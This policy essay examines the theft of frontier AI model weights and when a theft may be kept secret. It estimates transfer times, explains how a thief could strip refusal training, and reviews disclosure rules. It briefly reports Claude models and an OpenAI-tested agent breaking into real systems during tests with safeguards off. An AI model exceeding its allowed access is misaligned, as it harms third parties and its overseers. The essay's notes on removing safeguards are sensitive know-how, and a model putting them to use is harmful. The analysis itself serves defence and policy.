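The best evidence of why an intrusion was kept quiet is a document written at the time for someone who could have refused. The FBI's request to a judge in the Snake case is such a document, and it gives a reason and a time limit. F5 needed a written finding from the Justice Department. The reasoning behind that finding is still secret, but its date is public and shows how much of F5's silence it covered. OpenAI's executives may have had better reasons for staying quiet in 2023 than the two anonymous sources reported,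 but they did not have to present them to anyone outside the company.

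## What a thief could do with a frontier model before anyone is told

A state that stole a frontier model's weights would hold a copy that the developer could not recall, monitor or switch off. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) noted that a leading model had already leaked permanently at least once, and arguably twice, citing a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

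A thief still has to get the model file out, find enough chips to run it and remove its safeguards. The time these steps take determines how much harm he could do while investigators are watching or the developer is keeping quiet.

### Getting the file out

Frontier models already took up terabytes of storage in 2024, and RAND expected them to grow substantially. If a stolen file is two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, transferring it takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second, a speed many homes have, and 18.5 days at 10 megabits a second.

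| Average speed | Time for 2 terabytes | Time for 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |

A thief could produce the smaller file by storing each of the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16. Engineers often do this to make a model cheaper to run, though the model loses some accuracy. But the thief would have to do it on the developer's machines before sending the file, and somebody might notice.

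A thief could easily finish stealing a model during a watching period. OPM watched its first intruder for 68 days, long enough to move two terabytes at an average of 2.7 megabits a second. At the Postal Service, investigators learned 26 days after the first warning that a large file had left the network. A thief who started on the day of that warning and sent 10 megabits a second would have moved two terabytes a week before they noticed. If he worked only at night, as OPM's first intruder seems to have done, he would need about 37 twelve-hour nights, still within OPM's 68 days.

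A large developer's connections can carry far more than this, so the thief is limited mainly by how much he can send unnoticed. RAND considered the size of the weights an advantage for the defender because it makes a theft easier to monitor or prevent.

How well a thief's transfer blends in depends on where the defender measures the traffic. Suppose a million people are using a chatbot at once, and each receives 100 tokens (word fragments) a second at four bytes a token. The service sends out 3.2 gigabits of text a second, so a thief copying the weights at 10 megabits a second would add only 0.3 per cent. The same transfer would stand out on a machine that stores the weights and has no reason to contact the internet. RAND therefore recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and, in the longer term, physically limiting the bandwidth between those systems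 and the outside world.

Investigators who stop the transfer partway may prevent most of the harm. Each stolen personnel record is useful to a spy by itself, but a model with a large part missing would probably produce nonsense. At 100 megabits a second, investigators have less than two days to detect the transfer and stop it.

An employee could also carry the file out on a portable drive, and then these transfer times would not apply. RAND urged developers to give fewer people access to the weights and to set up programmes to detect disloyal staff.

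### Finding the chips and making the model run

The thief avoids most of what the developer spent. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for the computing used to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the stolen model, the thief needs only its architecture, which is the plan of how its weights fit together, and enough computing power to run it.

To run the model, a thief needs enough chip memory to hold its weights. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, has 640 gigabytes, so four servers could hold a two-terabyte file with some room to work, and one could hold the 500-gigabyte version. A government could probably find a few dozen chips even under strict export controls. A shortage would limit how many copies it could run at once, but would hardly stop it from running the model at all.

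Running the model is also cheap. RAND estimated in 2024 that it would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than $500 for 100 million. More recently, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a hacking test of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. That is the price for a customer, whereas a thief would pay for chips and electricity but not for the developer's research or profit.

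It is harder to estimate how long a thief would need to get the model running properly. RAND thought the architecture was more difficult to protect than the weights, because it is a small amount of information that many engineers need to know, and a thief might work it out from the weights. But the developer may have written its software for chips the thief doesn't have. A team that had also stolen this software might need only days, while one that had to write its own could need weeks. The thieves would do this work on their own machines, so investigators watching the developer's network would not see it.

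### Removing the safeguards

A stolen model runs without the developer's account monitoring or classifiers (separate programs that check requests and answers). But it keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, because that training is part of the weights.

Anthropic's operations show that its classifiers are separate from its models. In May 2025, the company first released models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. But until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on some of its contractors' traffic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's widely available Fable 5 also has the same weights as Mythos 5, which the company offers only to invited users. The main difference is that Fable 5 has more extensive classifiers, so someone who stole the weights of the public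 product would also have the restricted one.

The thief can undo the refusals by training the model further on harmful requests paired with full answers, until it is more likely to answer than refuse. This takes far less computation than the original training. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. It doesn't give a cost or a time for a frontier model, and a developer might have found ways to make refusals harder to remove from its newest model.

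A thief may not need to train the model further to get past its refusals. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), it occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after the testers asked again a few times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to get past. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk it into forbidden hacking help, it refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits and wider monitoring to accounts it considers high-risk. Somebody running a stolen copy would be outside those controls and could repeat and reword a request thousands of times.

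### What the copy could do to other networks

The best recent evidence comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no weakness planted for the models to find, and it followed many of the practices that security specialists recommend.

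GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical time and cost:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

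The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Without human help, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, something AISI had not seen in its test networks before.

AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so the results are a good guide to what a thief could do after removing the refusals, though not to what an ordinary customer could do. The test was also easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The sample was small, and a model that succeeded 90 per cent of the time would still win 12 runs out of 12 more than a quarter of the time.

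Other tests suggest real but uneven progress. Irregular, a security company that OpenAI worked with, tested models on 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none at the hardest level, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI still rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for hacking. By OpenAI's definition, such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support that rating for both models.

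Claude models have also entered real systems without permission, in three incidents that Anthropic described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). They were being tested with their hacking safeguards off, and a misconfigured test environment had given them internet access. The incidents were accidents, so they are weak evidence of what the same models could do for a spy service that chose the targets.

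A state could use a stolen model on many targets at once. If a real break-in took as long as the median GPT-6.2 Astra run, one copy running continuously could attempt about 93 break-ins during the Postal Service's 60 days of silence, which would cost about $16,000 at customer prices. A thousand copies could attempt more than 90,000. Far fewer would succeed, because many companies have active defenders, and people would still have to choose the targets and use what the copies stole. By comparison, the hackers who misused Claude in 2025 attacked only about 30 organisations.

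A state can already break into many networks, but it has a limited number of skilled hackers. A stolen model would let it attack targets that had not been worth a week of an expert's time, such as small towns' water systems. Anthropic (2026) reached a related conclusion from cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. It found that AI was more dangerous for helping attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources than for developing new exploits at scale.

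### Why the evidence on biology is weaker

Anthropic has also blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). Those attempts are evidence that people want such help, and a thief's copy would come without the classifiers meant to block such requests. But they don't show that the model could have led anyone to a working weapon. AISI could let a model attack a complete simulated network and count how often it got in, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon.

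A model also cannot supply materials, equipment or hands-on skill. A government that wanted such a weapon could employ its own biologists, so a stolen model would probably help its programme less than it would help an amateur. The danger would be greater if the government shared the stolen model or lost it to somebody else. The thieves might protect their copy no better than the developer protected the original.

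Laboratory work is slow, so for biology a few weeks' silence may matter less than the fact that anyone who obtained the model during those weeks would still have it years later.

### How long a stolen model keeps its lead

A stolen model is most valuable before anyone can legally download an equally good one. To measure how far open-weight models lag in hacking, AISI compared two Chinese ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.2, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

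The resulting gap of four to seven months was narrower than the six to ten months AISI had measured for models released between January and September 2025. If the narrower gap held, a state that stole a model on its release day would have a hacking advantage over users of open-weight models for perhaps four to seven months. Sixty days of silence would cover roughly 30 to 50 per cent of that time.

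This is a rough estimate. AISI tested few models and considered its results on simulated networks weaker evidence than its results on short tasks. It said it probably slightly underestimated what the open-weight models could do, but it also warned that they might not match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3's weak results in the later British and American tests suggest the gap may have widened again.

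A lead of several months can also matter a great deal. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. About seven months later, in mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into Zero Energy. A state with that lead could attack hardened networks while the best model it could download might still struggle with weakly defended ones.

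The thief might also steal a model better than the public one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic heavily used a model it called Model 2 internally and had no plans to release it. Anthropic said the model was noticeably better at many tasks than its other models. Someone who stole an unreleased model would have its abilities before any customer did, and outsiders would have no public version to test for clues about what the thief could do.

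Some of the stolen model's value lasts longer than the lead. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weights can reveal some of the techniques their developer used. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The thief could also train his own models on the stolen model's answers, as the Chinese companies did with Claude. Unlike them, he would not need false accounts or risk the developer deliberately giving him worse answers.

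A stolen model keeps its abilities as it ages. It becomes less dangerous mainly because defenders use newer models to find and fix flaws first. Large companies may do this within months, but a utility that takes months to install a firewall patch would remain an easy target even after the stolen model was no longer near the frontier.

### How well developers can keep a state out

RAND's 2024 study defined five levels of security for model weights, each for a more capable class of attacker.

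| Level | Attackers the defences would probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks |
| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading hacking organisations, such as state services |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

At the time, RAND concluded that nobody could protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers. The necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install. They include hardware that lets people use a model but not copy it, and completely isolated networks for research. Such isolation is hard to combine with selling access to millions of customers.

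On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that this was "well below what you need" against a state as capable as China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

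Anthropic objected to the Financial Times' description of the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, since outsiders can't see much of what separates one level from the next, such as which employees can read the weights and how closely anyone monitors the machines that store them. But outsiders can miss weaknesses as well as strengths, so the real level could be higher or lower than the rating.

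Neither Anthropic nor its critics think the company could reliably stop a determined state. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treated sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who string together previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for the company's safeguards at the time. The report added that no frontier developer met the standard needed to stop them, though Anthropic was investing heavily to reach it. The dispute over the rating is therefore mostly about how well Anthropic could stop criminals and ordinary insiders.

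Both companies are hiring people from American intelligence to counter foreign spies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). But attackers also have new tools. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with Claude's help. Breaking into one part of a company does not necessarily give an attacker its model weights, but a spy service would have more people and more time, and would not intend to report what it found.

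A developer that finds a state intruder near its weights may also be unable to tell whether they have already been stolen. F5 did not notice its intruders for at least a year, and the Postal Service needed almost four weeks after learning that a large file had left its systems to confirm what was in it. By the time an AI developer had confirmed what was taken, the thief could have finished the transfer, removed the model's refusals and started using the copy.

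## Weighing silence after a model theft

After a model's weights are stolen, silence can hide from the thief only that the developer and investigators have detected the theft, and perhaps how much they know about him. This is useful if a thief who thinks he is undetected would do something they could watch or stop. It is less useful once the developer has visibly shut him out, because he can then guess that the theft was detected.

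The case for secrecy therefore depends on whether the intruder can still enter the developer's network and whether the weights have already left it. These two facts give four situations.

### Before and after the weights leave

Investigators who find a state intruder before he has copied the weights might leave his access open for the usual reasons, and because his traffic may show which other developers the same group has entered. But the possible loss is far greater than at the Postal Service, and he could copy the whole model within days. Investigators can reasonably leave him connected only if they can keep the weights out of his reach, such as by moving them to machines with no route to the internet. They could also leave a decoy file of the right size, filled with meaningless numbers, and see where he sends it.

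If the developer evicts the intruder before he takes the weights, nobody has a stolen copy to misuse, so silence does the public little harm. The best remaining reason for silence is that the intruder's group may also be in other developers' networks and would hide better there if it read about the eviction. But those developers have the most to lose from not knowing, and warning them confidentially would preserve most of the secrecy. Silence is also only this harmless if the first developer is right that the weights never left. OPM was wrong about who was in its network for more than ten months after the Big Bang eviction.

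Leaving the intruder connected after he has copied some or all of the weights is the hardest choice to justify. Investigators will want to know whether his copy is complete. If he comes back for a particular file, they learn that he lacked it, but they also give him a chance to take it. Traffic records and copies of the disks are a safer way to find out. Cutting him off may keep an incomplete copy useless. Even if he has all the weights, leaving him connected lets him go on to take the software that runs the model, or the developer's next model. A few hours of watching might show where the file went, but weeks seem hard to justify.

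After the weights are stolen and the developer has closed the network, investigators can still try to find out where the thief is running his copy. An intelligence service might already be inside his systems, as the Dutch were inside Cozy Bear's. If he thinks nobody has noticed the theft, he may keep the copy in fewer places and use it less carefully. Disabling it is unlikely to work, because a state would presumably keep a backup offline. More realistically, the service could learn whom he plans to attack and warn them. This is the best argument for silence after a completed theft, but it requires a way of watching the thief, without which investigators can only hope for a lucky discovery.

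In any of these situations, the most valuable thing investigators could find is another developer whose systems the group has entered, because they may still be able to prevent a theft there. To prevent it, they would have to tell that developer about the intrusion.

### What a day of silence costs

A gain/loss assessment for a stolen model needs an estimate of the expected harm from each day of silence. A simple estimate multiplies three numbers: the chance that somebody misuses the model that day, the harm this would do, and the share of that harm a warning would prevent. The third number excludes harm that would have happened even with a warning.

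As an invented example, suppose the chance of misuse is 0.1 per cent a day, misuse would cause 10,000 units of harm, and a warning would prevent 30 per cent of that harm. Each day of silence then adds 0.001 × 10,000 × 0.3 = 3 units of expected harm. A unit can be anything, such as a million dollars of damage, as long as investigators value what they learn in the same units. If they expect silence to bring them intelligence worth 60 units, that justifies at most 20 days of it.

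Now suppose that confidential warnings avert 80 per cent of the preventable harm. The harm from keeping the theft from everyone else falls to 0.6 units a day, and the same intelligence justifies 100 days of silence. Without the warnings, the intelligence would have to be worth 300 units to justify a silence that long. Warnings this effective make the break-even period five times as long, whatever the other numbers are.

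The break-even point is the longest silence the intelligence could justify, but the best length is usually shorter. Suppose there are no confidential warnings, each day of silence does 3 units of harm, and investigators gain 50 units of intelligence in the first five days and another 10 over the next fifteen. Each of those later days adds only about two-thirds of a unit. If the investigators end the silence after five days, they come out 35 units ahead, but if they wait all twenty, the harm cancels the gain.

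### Why the sum is fragile

The break-even period of 100 days assumes that nobody leaks the secret. Suppose that, because more people now know, there is a 1 per cent chance each day that it gets out, and that investigators gain their 60 units only if the secret lasts until they are ready to act. The chance that it lasts 69 days is about one half, so the expected gain from a silence of that length is 30 units. The expected loss, counting only the days before a leak, is also 30 units, so the break-even period falls to 69 days. With a 5 per cent daily chance of a leak, it falls to about 35 days, which is still longer than the 20 days that silence without any warnings would justify.

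The chance of misuse is much harder to estimate. Investigators have no series of past thefts to count, and the chance depends on what a foreign government intends. If they are wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the answer changes by the same factor:

| Daily chance of misuse | Cost of a day's silence | Break-even without warnings | Break-even with confidential warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
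| 0.01% | 0.3 units | 200 days | 1,000 days |
| 0.1% | 3 units | 20 days | 100 days |
| 1% | 30 units | 2 days | 10 days |

Uncertainty about the chance of misuse is a reason to wait less time than the middle row suggests. If investigators think the three chances are equally likely, the average is 0.37 per cent a day, and a day of silence does an average of 11.1 units of harm. The intelligence then justifies about five days of silence without warnings, or 27 with them.

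The chance of an attack using the stolen model may be low while the thief is still getting it to run, and rise afterwards. But the later a warning comes, the less harm it prevents. A utility that needs six weeks to install a patch, for example, gets little from a warning in the week of the attack. A warning may therefore help most in the early days, when silence seems to be doing no harm.

Extreme harms can overwhelm the rest of the calculation. Suppose the original example also includes a chance of one in 100,000 each day that someone uses the model to cause a catastrophe worth 10 million units, and the 30 per cent stays the same. This adds 30 units a day to the expected harm of silence, so the intelligence justifies less than two days of silence instead of 20. Most of the answer now depends on the chance of catastrophe, but nobody could tell one in 100,000 from one in a million. An official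 who opposed disclosure could similarly justify a longer silence by adding a tiny chance that an announcement leads to war.

The sum should therefore be used to compare options and to make officials write down their assumptions, not as a measurement. The FBI could not show Congress that it had written down its assumptions in the Kaseya case.

### Who could act on a warning

The invented 30 and 80 per cent would be realistic only if enough people could do something useful with the news.

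Other AI developers could do the most to prevent a second theft. They could search their networks for the group's indicators of compromise, reduce the number of employees and machines that can read the weights, and check whether they use the same contractors as the victim. But they may not learn of the danger unless someone tells them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda by staff of RAND, the security company Irregular and other organisations, found that few established channels or norms govern what leading developers tell one another. An attack that one developer discovers often stays unknown to the others until it happens again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers also lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have.

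*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that developers share information about security incidents and suspicious staff with one another and with government agencies. This would be especially useful if an employee had stolen the weights, since the thief might apply to a competitor next.

Security staff at organisations such as utilities, hospitals and software companies could install patches faster, take control systems off the internet and keep logs for longer. They would also have an unusual advantage, because the developer still has the same model as the thief. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system for dangerous AI abilities, suggests that developers help governments use a worrying model to identify critical weaknesses. The developer could run its own copy against important software and give the makers a list of flaws that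 the thief's copy might also find. The makers could fix them without knowing why they had been sent the list.

Companies that rent out computing power could look for the stolen model on their machines. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents involving frontier models, argues that these companies may be in a unique position to identify who is running a stolen model and switch it off. This would work best against criminals or a state that was short of chips and rented them abroad, but it would not reach a state that used its own data centre. The companies would also need some way to recognise the model, since a thief who compresses or retrains it no longer has an identical file.

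Many firms that make DNA to order check each order against lists of dangerous sequences. A capable model might help a customer design a dangerous sequence that matches nothing on the lists. If firms were warned of the theft, they could check more carefully who is ordering and why, hold unusual orders and re-examine recent ones. These steps would do little to stop a government that makes its own DNA, but they would help more if the stolen model reached other people.

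Allied governments could do several of these things in their own countries, and their spies might know where the copy is. The European Union's AI Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Involving allies also risks leaks, as the Dutch found when American officials talked to reporters about Dutch access to Cozy Bear.

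Many of these recipients could act without being told about the theft. The FBI gave keys to Hive's victims without having to explain where they came from, and officials could tell a utility to install a patch by Friday without giving a reason. But unexplained instructions are easier to ignore, so the people asked to make the most disruptive changes may need to know the reason. A rival developer, for example, is unlikely to restrict its researchers' access to its own models because of an unexplained hint.

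### Whether publicity would make things worse

An official might agree to warn all these people and still oppose telling the public. News that a foreign state had taken a frontier model could cause panic among people who can do little to protect themselves. It could also speed up a race, with the country that lost the model rushing out the next one with less testing and other governments deciding to steal one too. Leaders who publicly accuse a rival may feel bound to retaliate, turning the theft into a crisis between states.

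Gekker and colleagues want the United States to state publicly that it would respond to a theft of weights, but they take some of these dangers seriously. They warn that overly rigid public commitments could increase the risk of escalation, and that publicly calling AI systems strategic targets could advertise how valuable and vulnerable they are. They also say that the US government can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation but finds it harder to produce publicly credible evidence, so the accused state can deny responsibility.

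These are good reasons to word an announcement carefully. It need not name the suspected state or describe how the intruder got in. When the Postal Service announced its breach, officials declined to say who was responsible. The theft of the OPM files was far more damaging, yet the United States and China negotiated an agreement on commercial espionage a few months after it became public. This is modest evidence that disclosure need not prevent diplomacy, because a state can't use personnel files to break into thousands of networks, as it might with a stolen model.

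Silence would not prevent a race either. The thief's government and the government keeping the secret both know the model was stolen, so both can already speed up. Most legislators don't know, and they might have wanted to slow the race down.

Silence also has diplomatic risks. A thief who expects no response is less deterred from trying again, and Gekker and colleagues argue that adversaries may already consider the risk of stealing American AI acceptable. A leak could also cause more alarm than an announcement, because the public would learn of the theft and its concealment at the same time.

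Public discussion can also improve the response. In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI said its own models had done it during a test. Arnold and Llerena write that outside experts were invaluable in working out what the incident meant and which facts were still missing. But Hugging Face was the victim of an accident, and its announcement did not have to accuse a government.

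Secrecy justified by the fear of panic also has no end date, because the thief will still have the model next year and the news will still be frightening. Officials could use the argument to justify a short delay while they prepare an announcement, but it does not justify hiding the theft from other developers and network defenders, since a confidential warning to them would not start a public panic.

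### A duty to warn people whose lives are in danger

American officials already have written procedures for two similar choices. One is Intelligence Community Directive 191, ODNI's *Duty to Warn*. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, signed it in July 2015, formalizing an obligation that in principle went back decades, according to FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015).

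Under the directive, an intelligence agency with "credible and specific information" about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The victim need not be American, and the target can be a place or an institution.

An agency can waive the duty if the victim already knows of the threat or there is no reasonable way to reach them. It also need not warn terrorists, drug traffickers or people at risk only because they have joined an armed conflict. The exception most relevant to a stolen model covers warnings that would "unduly endanger" American personnel, sources, methods or operations, or those of a foreign government that supplied the information.

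One senior officer confirms that the threat meets the test, and a different one decides on any waiver. If the agency is unsure whether the threat is serious enough, and no exception applies, it should warn. If agencies disagree and their heads cannot settle the matter, the director of national intelligence helps to resolve it. Agencies must keep a record either way, including the reasons for any decision not to warn.

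The directive also explains how to warn someone without revealing the source. Where possible, the agency prepares an unclassified warning that leaves out how it learned of the threat. It can deliver the warning anonymously if that is the only way to protect the source. The agency consults the FBI before warning a victim in the United States, but if the threat is too imminent, it can deliver the warning at once and tell the FBI within five days.

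A theft of weights would seldom meet the directive's test. A month after Clapper signed it, the national-security blog emptywheel took up the question in *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015). The directive's published text does not mention cyberattacks. It would presumably cover a plan to poison a particular town's water through its control system, because lives would be at stake in a known place, but not the theft of a model by a foreign state that had yet to choose a target.

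The directive's strengths as a template for a new rule are that agencies must justify silence rather than disclosure, and must do so in writing. Its exception for sources and methods would cause trouble, however, because almost any news of a stolen model could endanger a source. The directive does not define "unduly" or say when a waiver expires. The two officers also work for the same agency, which may value its source more highly than an outsider would. The directive also gives victims no legal right to a warning.

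### Deciding whether to reveal a software flaw

When an agency such as the NSA finds a software flaw that the maker does not know about, it can tell the maker, who can then fix the flaw for everyone, or keep it secret and use it for spying. The White House published its rules for making this choice in November 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) reports that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked a collection of the NSA's attack tools in 2016. The Washington Times (2017) noted that attackers had since used lost government tools in large-scale attacks. The government had kept its tools secret but could not recover the copies that leaked, much as an AI developer could not recover a stolen model.

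*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosing a software flaw "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. Officials consider how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do and whether users would install a patch. They weigh these factors against what the government could learn by using the flaw and whether it could learn the same thing another way. They also consider relations with companies and other countries.

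The decision belongs to a board of several departments and agencies, including the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense, and the CIA. The members try to reach consensus and vote if they can't, and an agency that objects can take the matter to the National Security Council. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year. It can also choose a middle course, such as telling allied governments in confidence or giving some organisations protective advice without revealing the flaw.

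For a stolen model, this is better than letting a single agency decide, because officials who would have to deal with the damage have a vote. But a review after a year would be too late when the model's lead may last only months. Even the board's usual monthly meetings could come after the thief had finished copying the weights. The rules also exempt some flaws covered by agreements with partners or involved in sensitive operations, and the details of those exemptions are classified. A similar exemption for model thefts could cover the cases that most need an outside check.

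The government also has less to gain from hiding a theft than from hiding a flaw. It can use a secret flaw to gather intelligence for years, while hiding the theft of a model only helps it learn about the thief. If officials have to show an overriding interest before keeping a useful flaw from its maker, they should have to show at least as much before keeping a theft from the people it puts at risk.

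### Proposals for handling stolen weights

Several proposals address stolen weights directly or are broad enough to cover them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a hypothetical single US-led project to build very advanced AI have emergency plans in case a well-resourced state steals its weights. It also recommends plans for other crises, including a nuclear-armed country threatening war.

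*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency would coordinate emergency containment if appropriate. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to explain in writing why the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened one of the claims in that explanation would count as an incident. If the developer had claimed that nobody could steal the weights, a theft would qualify even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

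Gekker and colleagues write that no office in the United States government is responsible for extending its existing deterrence policies to threats against AI, and that there are no clear procedures for detecting a model theft, attributing it or repairing the damage. They propose exercises in which developers and officials rehearse a theft, written playbooks that say who can order disruptive steps, and a centre through which developers could share information about attacks. They also want a detailed, largely classified response policy with a shorter public version. They based their priorities on the views of more than 20 experts, who ranked a deterrence strategy first and information sharing second. Some of the authors disclose that they work for a company that sells AI security services, but rehearsals would be useful regardless of who ran them.

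A rehearsal could also test the decision about secrecy by having participants say on the first day whom they would warn and what would make them end the secrecy. Notifying an agency quickly doesn't settle how long the agency may keep the theft secret.

### Confidential reports under state law

Two state laws require AI developers to report serious incidents confidentially. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to the risk-management publisher IRMI. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

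Filing these reports need not make a theft public. Both states exempt them from public-records requests and let officials share them with other parts of government, so a developer could use a report to warn federal agencies confidentially. The states will also publish yearly summaries without developers' names. Because there are so few frontier developers, a thief could learn from even an anonymous mention of stolen weights that someone had noticed, but officials must leave out information that would compromise national security.

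In the meantime, SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages those risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could probably say nothing about a theft for a while, but it would risk violating the law if it assured the public that its weights were safe.

The larger problem is that most thefts would not have to be reported. Under SB 53, unauthorised copying of the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York's law originally listed the theft of weights among its examples of reportable incidents, according to the National Law Review, but the state has since amended it. Arnold and Llerena report that California, New York and Illinois now define critical safety incidents identically, and argue that developers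 should have to report a model theft even if it has not yet harmed anyone. Because the reports are confidential, this change would give officials time to warn people without requiring a public announcement of the theft.
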